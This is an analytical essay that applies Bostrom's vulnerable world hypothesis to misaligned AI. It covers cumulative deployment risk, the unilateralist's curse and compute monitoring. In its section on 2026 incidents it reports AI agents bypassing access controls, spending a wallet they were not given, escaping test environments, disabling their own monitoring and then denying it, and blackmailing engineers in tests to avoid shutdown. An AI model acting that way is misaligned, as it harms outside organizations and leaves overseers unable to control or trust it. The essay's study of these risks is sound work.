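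The speed of the harm also matters. Bostrom notes that governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape, because emissions take time to reach dangerous levels. That approach could work for AI if authority passed from people to machines over decades, but not if a flaw made thousands of firms' systems fail in the same week. The sudden failure is closer to Bostrom's hypothetical version of global warming in which temperatures shoot up abruptly.

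Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. In the example of the 10,000 firms, a tax of slightly more than $2 million on delegation would remove the incentive to delegate. Setting such a tax in practice would be much harder. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but there is no comparable unit of authority handed to AI, and the danger from one firm's agents depends on how many other firms use the same model. Nielsen also notes that it is difficult to tax future harms along with immediate ones, and that AI models can benefit people who don't pay for them.

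The comparison with pollution also assumes that no single deployment could cause devastation. That may be true of AI agents that manage a firm's purchasing or answer its customers. But if a system could escape human control and cause devastation by itself, one careless firm would be enough, even if every other firm showed restraint.

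## How many careless or overconfident developers would it take?

One careless developer would be enough if its system could devastate civilization by itself. The risk therefore depends on how many developers can deploy such a system and how likely each is to do so carelessly. Bostrom makes a similar argument about people who want to cause destruction, but it needs some changes to apply to people who mean no harm.

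### The apocalyptic and the reckless

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual includes people driven by ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or a plan to extort money, and a few who just want to see what would happen. He estimates that it makes up more than one person in a million, but this does not count people who would deploy dangerous AI because they were careless or too sure it was safe, whom we can call the reckless residual.

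| | Apocalyptic residual | Reckless residual |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Plausibly more than one person in a million | Unknown, but probably a much larger share of those able to deploy |
| Motive | Hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, curiosity | Profit, ambition, convenience, or a sincere wish to do good |
| Response to punishment | None, even if punishment is certain | Strong if the penalty is for careless deployment, weak if it is only for causing a disaster |
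| Response to evidence of danger | May become more interested | May stop, if they believe the evidence |

The reckless residual is probably larger because reckless developers expect no serious harm, and people are more willing to do something the less harm they expect from it. Bostrom notes, for example, that far more people would take part in malicious hacking than would use nuclear weapons.

Suppose 5,000 people could each release a dangerous system. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the chance that the group includes at least one of them is about half a per cent. If one in a hundred is reckless, the group includes 50 reckless people.

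One in a hundred is only a guess at the share of developers who are careless or overconfident, but the disagreement among experts suggests the share is not tiny. Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun have both run AI laboratories, but their views of the risk differ so much that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If the pessimists are right, some capable and well-informed people would deploy systems they ought to hold back.

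Reckless developers respond to punishment, but punishing them for skipping precautions can work better than punishing them for causing a disaster. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million will treat a $10 billion penalty for causing one as an expected cost of $10,000. A $10 million fine for skipping an inspection, with an even chance of getting caught, has an expected cost of $5 million, even to a developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong. Neither penalty would stop someone who wanted the disaster and was willing to die in it.

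Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would give many other people the idea of doing the same. A serious AI accident would be more likely to frighten careless developers into taking precautions, although an overconfident developer might blame it on a rival's incompetence.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can end up in the reckless residual without being reckless by temperament. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group of well-meaning people will take harmful actions too often if each can act alone on their own judgment, because the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought that a few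 rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical model, N actors each consider the same action. It has a true value V for the world, which does not depend on who takes it. Each actor's estimate of V contains a random error, and each acts if the estimate comes out positive. If V is negative, the chance that a given actor wrongly sees a positive value is:

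p = 1 − F(−V)

Here F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with 20.

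Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. The average of the 20 estimates would probably be close to the true value of −1, but the highest would typically be around +0.9, and only the highest determines whether anyone acts. If the action is releasing a powerful model that anyone can copy, 19 developers who correctly hold back cannot undo a release by the twentieth.

Actors who understand the problem can correct for it, as sensible bidders do at auctions. The winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad actions are equally common in the model, each of four actors should go ahead only when their own estimate is above 1. In the example, this reduces the chance of a harmful action from 50 to about 9 per cent. If one of the four ignores the rule, the chance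 rises to about 21 per cent.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the claim that the curse afflicts any group of agents, however rational. The objection is right, but developers can correct for the curse only if they know they are in this situation and roughly how many others are in it too. A company convinced that its tests are better than everyone else's would see no need to raise its threshold for acting.

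Another objection is that people who defied prevailing opinion have often done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have been valuable mainly because past societies were too deferential to authority. A stronger reply for misaligned AI is that historians can study only the mistakes that humanity survived, so even an excellent record is weak evidence about an action that could end civilization.

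### Adding up small risks

The model concerns many judgments about one action, but AI developers also build separate systems, each with its own chance of going wrong. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance of a disastrous deployment. The chance that all N avoid disaster is 0.99<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99<sup>N</sup>. It passes 50 per cent at 69 developers and 95 per cent at about 300. A few developers could also create a high cumulative chance of disaster by deploying one risky system after another.

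The calculation gives the same answer if one developer in a hundred, chosen at random, is certain to cause a disaster and the rest are perfectly safe. So even if developers have a very good safety record on average, a disaster is still likely when there are hundreds of them.

But real developers' risks are not independent, because developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar training methods and tests. The table compares three situations in which each developer's own risk is 1 per cent.

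| Developers | Independent risks | Shared uncertainty about alignment | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% | 1% |

In the middle case, there is a 10 per cent chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and if it is easy, none of them will. However many developers there are, the total chance of a disaster can't exceed 10 per cent, because that is the chance that alignment is hard. In the last case, all the developers use the same safety method, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, so either they all cause a disaster or none of them does.

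Correlation between developers' failures makes the total risk lower than the simple calculation suggests, but it also makes restricting the number of developers less useful. If they all use the same method and it has a fatal flaw, five developers are as dangerous as 500. If the uncertainty is instead about whether alignment is hard, the number of developers matters only if it is. In that case, five developers would have a 41 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and 50 would have a more than 99 per cent chance.

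Sharing evidence can help or hurt, and developers gain from pooling it only if they collected it separately. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, four developers who make separate estimates and act on the average have about a 2 per cent chance of going ahead wrongly, compared with 50 per cent if each acts alone. If all four rely on a single test from the start, the chance is 16 per cent.

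### Who could deploy such a system?

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. If only the few companies that train such models could build a dangerous system, and each had a 1 per cent chance of deploying it disastrously, the combined chance of disaster would be close to the 5 per cent in the table.

Falling costs could quickly increase the number of actors. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in one year and $455 in three. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, which would bring the cost after three years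 to between $1,000 and $8,000.

The cost of running a model with a given capability falls fastest when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye find that it initially falls about 75-fold a year, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. One explanation they suggest is that companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. These figures don't include the cost of training a model. Cheaper use lets more people deploy AI, but if they have to run it on the developer's servers, the developer can still refuse or stop them.

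That control disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average gap since January at about four months. The real gap may be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

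Hacking ability is especially relevant to whether an AI system could escape control, and open-weight models are somewhat further behind in this area. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measures the gap at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Hardware limits the spread for a little longer, since the largest models need more than a home computer. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

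If these gaps persist, a few companies might have a dangerous capability to themselves for less than a year before thousands of groups could use it. Extra caution by the leading companies would help during that time, but Bostrom warns that a careful first actor achieves little if many incautious ones soon follow with the same technology.

The spread could be less dangerous than one would expect from the number of users. One reason is that few organizations are in a position to publish the weights of a highly capable model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts 16 notable open releases. Governments could also restrict such releases, although Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.

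Copies of one model share its flaws, so a thousand people using the same model do not create a thousand independent risks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, but they would run on far fewer models. Users can still create new risks by retraining a model, removing its restrictions or giving it access to important systems.

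The leading companies will also have stronger systems by the time others catch up, and could use them for defense. A model that could have overwhelmed the world's computer networks in January might face much better security by June. This protection depends on the stronger systems being aligned and on people installing the defenses in time.

### Do optimists become developers?

The unilateralist's curse assumes that the actors' errors are random, but the people able to deploy powerful AI are not a random sample. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem when they consider letting everyone capable of an action vote on it. Some people are incapable of the action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote that excludes them would favor going ahead.

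Self-selection could make the curse much stronger. In the earlier example, the true value of the action is −1 and about 16 per cent of people wrongly believe it is positive. If 1,000 groups consider building the technology and only those with a positive estimate do so, about 160 will enter the field. All of them are wrong, and all will go ahead unless they learn something new. By contrast, five groups chosen at random would have a 58 per cent chance of including at least one willing to act.

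People can also leave a project when they change their minds. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. He later joined the Manhattan Project but left after concluding he had overestimated the German threat. Many of his colleagues carried on even after Germany's defeat. Rotblat's departure made the group more favorable to the bomb on average, even though nobody else had changed their mind.

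Believing that AI is dangerous does not reliably keep people from developing it. Amodei and Paul Christiano both took leading roles at AI companies despite their concern about the risk, and some people join the field because they are worried and think careful developers should be at the front of it. So we should not assume that developers are mostly people who think AI is safe.

However, selection can work on a different belief, that taking part does more good than harm. People who think AI is very dangerous and doubt this tend to stay away. The developers who remain may therefore be too confident in their own carefulness, even if they are realistic about the danger in general.

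### Type-1 without malice

Suppose 1,000 groups have access to an AI system that could devastate civilization if someone deployed it without proper precautions. Of these, 990 are careful, but 10 skip the safety tests or misread the results, and one of those 10 causes a catastrophe.

None of Bostrom's types quite fits. Type-1 requires malice, and Type-0 requires developers to have applied an ordinary amount of scrutiny, which the careless groups did not. Type-2a and Type-2b require incentives that would sway a wide range of ordinary actors, but 99 per cent of the groups in this example were careful.

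The example is closest to Type-1, because the danger comes from giving a destructive capability to so many actors that a small minority is enough to cause catastrophe. Bostrom's definition counts only actors willing to destroy, but his reasoning extends to careless ones. He argues that for any action, however "imprudent, immoral, or self-defeating", some fraction of people will choose it.

Two changes would let the definition cover careless deployment. The residual would have to include reckless actors as well as apocalyptic ones, and the semi-anarchic default condition, which now covers only diversity of motives, would have to include diversity of judgment. Even if everyone on Earth wanted the best for humanity, some would misjudge what was safe, and with enough actors one of those mistakes could be fatal.

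Widening Type-1 to include careless developers weakens the link between type and remedy. Bostrom proposes intrusive policing for Type-1 vulnerabilities because no penalty deters the people involved. But careless developers can respond to inspections, fines and better evidence, so preventing their mistakes might require much less force.

Misaligned AI does not yet meet even the wider definition, because only a few companies have the most capable systems. It would if a dangerous capability spread to hundreds of groups whose mistakes were largely independent. For now, Type-0 and Type-2a describe the danger better, because a few developers might share the same mistaken belief (Type-0) or push one another into taking risks (Type-2a).

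## Is misaligned AI one dangerous invention or a series of separate gambles?

In Bostrom's urn, people draw each technology once. If the ability to build very capable AI is a single black ball, civilization is in danger from the day somebody draws it. But developers release new AI systems every few months, and one might be safe while the next is not. So we could also picture each deployment as a new draw with its own risk.

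If misaligned AI is a single dangerous invention, people have to leave the semi-anarchic default condition before anyone builds it, or very soon afterwards. If each deployment is a separate gamble, they may survive several, learn from them and make the next one safer. Bostrom's account allows for this, since he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A vulnerability to misaligned AI would open when systems became capable enough to cause devastation, and close if developers learned to align such systems reliably or if defenses became strong enough to contain them.

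### How the risk adds up

Let r<sub>i</sub> be the risk that deployment i causes a catastrophe, given that all the earlier ones did not. The chance of getting through n deployments is then:

(1 − r<sub>1</sub>)(1 − r<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − r<sub>n</sub>)

The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus this product. The table shows how it grows under three assumptions.

| Deployments | Constant risk of 2% | Risk starts at 2% and halves each time | 20% chance that a shared method always fails |
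|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 20% |
| 50 | 64% | 4% | 20% |
| 200 | 98% | 4% | 20% |

If nobody learns from earlier deployments and each new one carries the same small risk, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain after enough deployments. The vulnerable world hypothesis could therefore be true of AI even if no individual system were likely to cause devastation.

If the risk halves with each deployment, the total risk hardly rises after the first few. Slower learning would also limit the total. If the risk fell by 10 per cent each time, from 2 per cent to 1.8 and so on, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent. But if systems became more dangerous as they became more powerful, and the risk grew by 5 per cent each time instead, the total would reach about 99 per cent after 50 deployments.

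The last column of the table represents the single-ball case. The first deployment shows whether the shared method works, so later deployments add no risk.

A long run without a catastrophe is weak evidence about which column we are in. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a constant risk and a halving risk are equally likely. After 50 safe deployments, they should still give the constant risk a probability of about 27 per cent, because a world with that risk has a better than one in three chance of getting through all 50. Safe deployments of weak systems are even weaker evidence about whether a shared method fails only above some level of capability.

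Smaller failures are more common, so they provide better evidence. If developers are learning, each new system should have fewer serious incidents per task, including in situations the developers did not train for, and old problems should not return in new forms. If different companies' systems keep failing in the same way, a shared flaw is more likely.

### A standing state of vulnerability

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, combines elements of both pictures. The researchers expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause loss of control if something set it off. People might create this state by giving a system wide permissions in military or government work because their rivals were doing the same. A system might also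 create it by exploiting security flaws to gain access nobody meant it to have.

After that, only a catalyst is missing. One possible catalyst is misalignment, and another is what Stix and colleagues call "pure malfunction", in which a system has no unintended aims but breaks in a way nobody foresaw. For example, when users asked early GPT models about one very rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving alignment would not prevent such malfunctions.

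To stay safe, a system would have to avoid both catalysts for as long as it was in service. Otherwise, loss of control would follow at once or remain "suspended", perhaps because safeguards were holding or because the system was still accumulating resources. Any change in the system's abilities, tasks or permissions would put its safety in doubt again. Stix and colleagues conclude that most pathways eventually lead to loss of control, and that unless the chance of a catalyst is zero, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". They advise society to avoid the state of vulnerability if it can, and otherwise to try to keep loss of control permanently suspended through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can affect, and emergency plans.

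The number of unsafe pathways does not show how probable they are, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate this. Nor is disaster inevitable just because every deployment carries some risk. If the risk starts at 2 per cent and halves with each deployment, the total stays below 4 per cent. Their argument about malfunctions also depends heavily on defining the vulnerable state as one in which a catalyst is enough to cause loss of control. AI systems malfunction all the time, but a malfunction such as explaining the wrong word is far less serious than seizing a power grid. Stix and colleagues also count disasters that people could contain at great cost, many of which would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. They argue more convincingly that people must recheck a system's safety after every change than that devastation is coming.

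### Can safety work postpone failure until it is worse?

Safety work might make the eventual disaster larger if it lets people build and trust more powerful systems. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this in *AI Safety* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Without the chalk she might break a few bones, but the longer fall it makes possible could kill her.

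Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

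It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up.

The obvious assumption to question is that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible programmers and regulators, and that it requires near-perfect precision while destruction requires none. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure falls fast enough with each new system, the world may never have one. But while the possible damage is still growing, that chance would have to fall very fast to keep the expected harm from rising. If each system could do ten times as much damage as the last, halving the chance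 of failure would still make the expected harm five times larger.

There may also be a limit to the damage. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a note that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. They think AI might be able to do worse than kill everyone. But if we set that possibility aside, delaying a failure that would already be fatal gives people more time without making the outcome worse.

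A more serious weakness is that the argument considers only the first failure. A fall ends the climber's climb, at least for that day, but AI developers might carry on after a small disaster, and the large one could then happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but obviously we should still save the village. They answer that AI may be different, because an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one. But then early failures are useful largely because people learn from them, and Cappelen and colleagues argue elsewhere that people are unlikely to learn fast enough.

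Still, even a small lesson from an accident could save many lives. Suppose a safety measure would prevent an accident that kills 10,000 people, and a later system has a 20 per cent chance of killing a billion. If the accident would have frightened people into reducing that 20 per cent by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would have saved 10,000 lives in expectation, as many as it killed. I invented these figures, and they do not justify letting the accident happen, because people might learn the same lesson from a failure that killed nobody. The safety measure might also reduce the later risk directly. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handholds to the rock could be a great idea, since handholds make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. A monitor that can stop an AI agent mid-task has a similar double benefit.

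The argument works best against measures that make a system just reliable enough for people to trust it with more dangerous work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports coding tests in which researchers had written the start of the model's response. Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that does damage half as often is safer only if people don't respond by giving it much more access.

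### Do survivable failures teach enough?

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several reports of AI agents doing things nobody had authorized. None of these incidents came close to devastating civilization, so they are a good test of whether developers can learn from failures they survive.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent some of them to complete a task. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's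 *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents also weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during tasks, and that one later denied it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) returns to the UK AI Security Institute's tests from the summer. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5, without the usual safeguards against hacking, took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations.

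Developers learned from these failures, including some of each other's. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, which uncovered its first three incidents. Anthropic then built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI also seems to be noticing problems sooner. It did not know about three of its June incidents until August or September, but it had disclosed an October 6 incident by the time Forlini's article appeared ten days later.

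Slow detection makes it hard to tell whether incidents are becoming rarer. Most of OpenAI's known cases date from May and June, which may mean that its fixes worked or that it hasn't found the later cases yet. Anthropic also missed a January incident in its July review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

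Many of the fixes removed the models' opportunity to misbehave without changing their tendency to do so. A model with no internet access cannot break into a website during a test, but customers will want agents that can use the internet. In one follow-up experiment, Anthropic altered the record of an incident to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Laboratory tests cannot settle whether that is true, because, as *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) points out, some failures appear only once a model is used by the full range of real users.

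Changing the tendency itself is harder, though not hopeless. In tests, some earlier models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its own misbehavior on one test to about zero. The effects of training can therefore carry over to new situations, but a better score on the original test does not show that they have. Other Anthropic case studies describe different failures, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

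An unnoticed failure could make the next one more likely. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, who explains the Hugging Face break-in by saying that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes it more common. The automated grader that assessed OpenAI's hospital-data model marked some of the model's responses correct. In OpenAI's October 6 incident, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports. If developers rely on such graders, training might increase the risk from one system to the next.

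The incidents also suggest that the risks from different companies' systems are partly shared. Models from two rival companies worked around restrictions to finish their tasks. This might be because both companies train models to be persistent, but many of the cases came from similar hacking tests, which could also explain the resemblance.

So far, developers have shown that they can quickly make their tests safer, but not that each new model is less inclined to misbehave. The evidence does not support assuming that the risk falls by half or more with each deployment. Both companies have slowed or paused some training and releases, but according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), neither is stopping.

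### Is it safer to draw faster, or to look first?

Slower progress should be safer if developers need time to learn from each failure, but Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Bostrom's proposals, uses the urn to argue that faster progress is safer. In his model, people draw balls at random, and some white balls are antidotes to particular black ones, as a cheap vaccine might be to an engineered virus. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote, so a black ball is dangerous only if it is drawn before its antidote. If an urn contains just one black ball and its antidote, someone who draws one at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first, while someone who draws both together is safe.

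Drawing several balls at once helps much less when the urn holds more balls. With 98 harmless balls added, drawing ten at a time instead of one raises the chance that the antidote arrives in time from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent.

Tabarrok also argues that faster progress shortens the wait for an antidote. Suppose a black ball creates a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and its antidote is ten years away. The total risk is about 18 per cent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the antidote would arrive in five years, and the risk would fall to about 10 per cent. But if each deployment carried the 2 per cent risk, and developers went from one deployment a year to two, they would still deploy ten systems before the antidote arrived, and the risk would stay at about 18 per cent. Misaligned AI is probably closer to this second case, and developers would also have less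 time to test each system.

One commenter objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. A dangerous technology may cause disaster with a single use, while the protection against it may have to be in place everywhere. Tabarrok replied that a technology counts as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the black ball when people draw both at once. This answers the objection but leaves open whether misaligned AI has an antidote. The model supports speeding up alignment research and defenses more than it supports speeding up everything. Tabarrok is happy for individual researchers to make that choice, but he doubts that governments would make it well, and he opposes a global state.

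Ćirković wants people to use his map of technologies to look into the urn before drawing from it, because policing, governance and people's motives matter only once a dangerous technology exists. One way to make the map is "exploratory engineering", working out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. Another is to combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations into a ranking of possible technologies. He answers critics who think the task is too complex by saying that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. But this example also counts against the map, because Wright knew more about airplanes than almost anyone and still could not foresee what they would be able to do.

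If AI is a single black ball, it is already on the map of dangerous technologies, since many researchers identified highly capable AI as dangerous years ago. The map would help less if each deployment is a separate gamble, because two companies could use nearly the same technology and produce one aligned system and one misaligned one, which would both appear at the same place on the map. Mapping combinations of abilities and permissions, such as long-term planning together with control of a power grid, would be more useful. Stix and colleagues recommend something similar when they ask developers and governments to review what each system is for and what it can access. Such a review could identify deployments that are too dangerous to attempt while nobody can tell which systems are aligned.

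## Would mass surveillance prevent the deployment of misaligned AI?

A government can stop a dangerous deployment only if it finds out in time. The most drastic source of warning Bostrom discusses is the High-tech Panopticon, a system for monitoring everyone constantly. Most of what it monitored would not help prevent the deployment of misaligned AI. As long as dangerous systems need large data centers, governments could learn much more by tracking computer chips.

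### The High-tech Panopticon

In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the officers are also under constant watch. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how people could misuse the system.

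Bostrom writes that if the cost of surveillance fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He gives no GDP figure. In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market prices (about $88 trillion) and 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

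The claim was therefore true only at purchasing power parity. That measure suits the wages of local officers, but countries buy cameras and servers at world prices. The world economy has since grown to around $120 trillion at market prices, so $140 for each of 8.3 billion people would come to just under 1 per cent of it.

This correction barely weakens Bostrom's argument, since he expects the system to pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The bigger problem is that the system would cost poor countries a larger share of GDP than the average. It would cost 14 per cent of GDP in a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person, and Bostrom says that for the worst technologies, every country would need it.

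The software would also have to be very accurate. Bostrom imagines that after a few nuclear attacks, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would produce eight million false suspects worldwide, or about 1,000 for each plotter. To get down to a hundred for each plotter, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

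### Why surveillance fits Type-1 better than AI

Bostrom ties surveillance mainly to Type-1 vulnerabilities, because there the police have to stop practically every attempt before it happens.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from governments or other powerful actors, and a government that can watch all its citizens is no less likely to race against another. Bostrom thinks surveillance might even increase the danger. The bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax people, conscript them and spread propaganda, and surveillance would strengthen that ability. Surveillance might also make arms treaties easier to verify, but he considers a harmful overall effect equally plausible.

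For now, misaligned AI is closer to Type-2a and Type-0 than to Type-1. Two rival states could each put their own population under mass surveillance and still race each other to build AI. Surveillance might even make it easier to race in secret, because employees under constant watch would struggle to report a violation to anyone abroad. In a Type-0 case, surveillance would not prevent the release of a misaligned system, because everyone would believe it was safe, including the officers monitoring the engineers.

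According to Bostrom, whether surveillance can prevent a destructive act depends on how long the act takes, how visible it is, and whether observers can distinguish it from harmless behavior. Someone building a bomb has to handle recognizable parts, but an engineer deploying a misaligned AI system types the same commands as one deploying an aligned system, and may not know which kind it is. Once deployed, an AI agent can work for days without anyone operating it. Training is much easier to observe, because it can occupy thousands of chips for months.

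### How governments could monitor computing power

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for monitoring computing power rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings that use a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and inspectors can measure how much calculation the chips do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how states could check one another's large AI projects, which they define as those using thousands of high-end chips for several months. Their scheme leaves smaller users alone. Combined with similar proposals, it would work roughly like this:

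1. Chipmakers and sellers report each transfer of advanced chips, and owners of large clusters declare what they have. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal to give each chip a physical identifier and list it in an international registry.
2. Inspectors follow a random sample of chips from the factory until someone destroys them. They also visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
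3. Governments look for hidden data centers using satellite and infrared images, electricity records and intelligence. Inspectors then visit suspicious sites.
4. Companies declare what each large cluster has been doing, including which models it trained and on what data. Inspectors rerun random parts of the training to see if they get the same results. They use power meters, or devices that record traffic between chips, to look for undeclared work.
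5. Inspectors test the declared models against the agreed safety rules.
6. Employees can report violations confidentially, and inspectors interview them. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project might need many people to keep quiet.

Sampling makes chip inspections much less intrusive than the Panopticon. Suppose a registry lists a million chips, and a government has secretly moved 10,000 of them to a hidden cluster. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one missing. If police checked 300 people at random in a country of a million with a single bomb-maker, they would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding the bomb-maker.

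Inspectors would have to arrive without much warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes a US bill on chip smuggling for requiring only "periodic" audits, since a company that knew the date could move the evidence beforehand. Audits are also only one of several methods the bill would allow.

Chips can also prove where they are by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server receives an answer within 10 milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers together can narrow down the location. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

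Location verification is weakest at identifying the chip. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could answer a location check from somewhere other than where the chip is. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying chips by physical features of the hardware instead.

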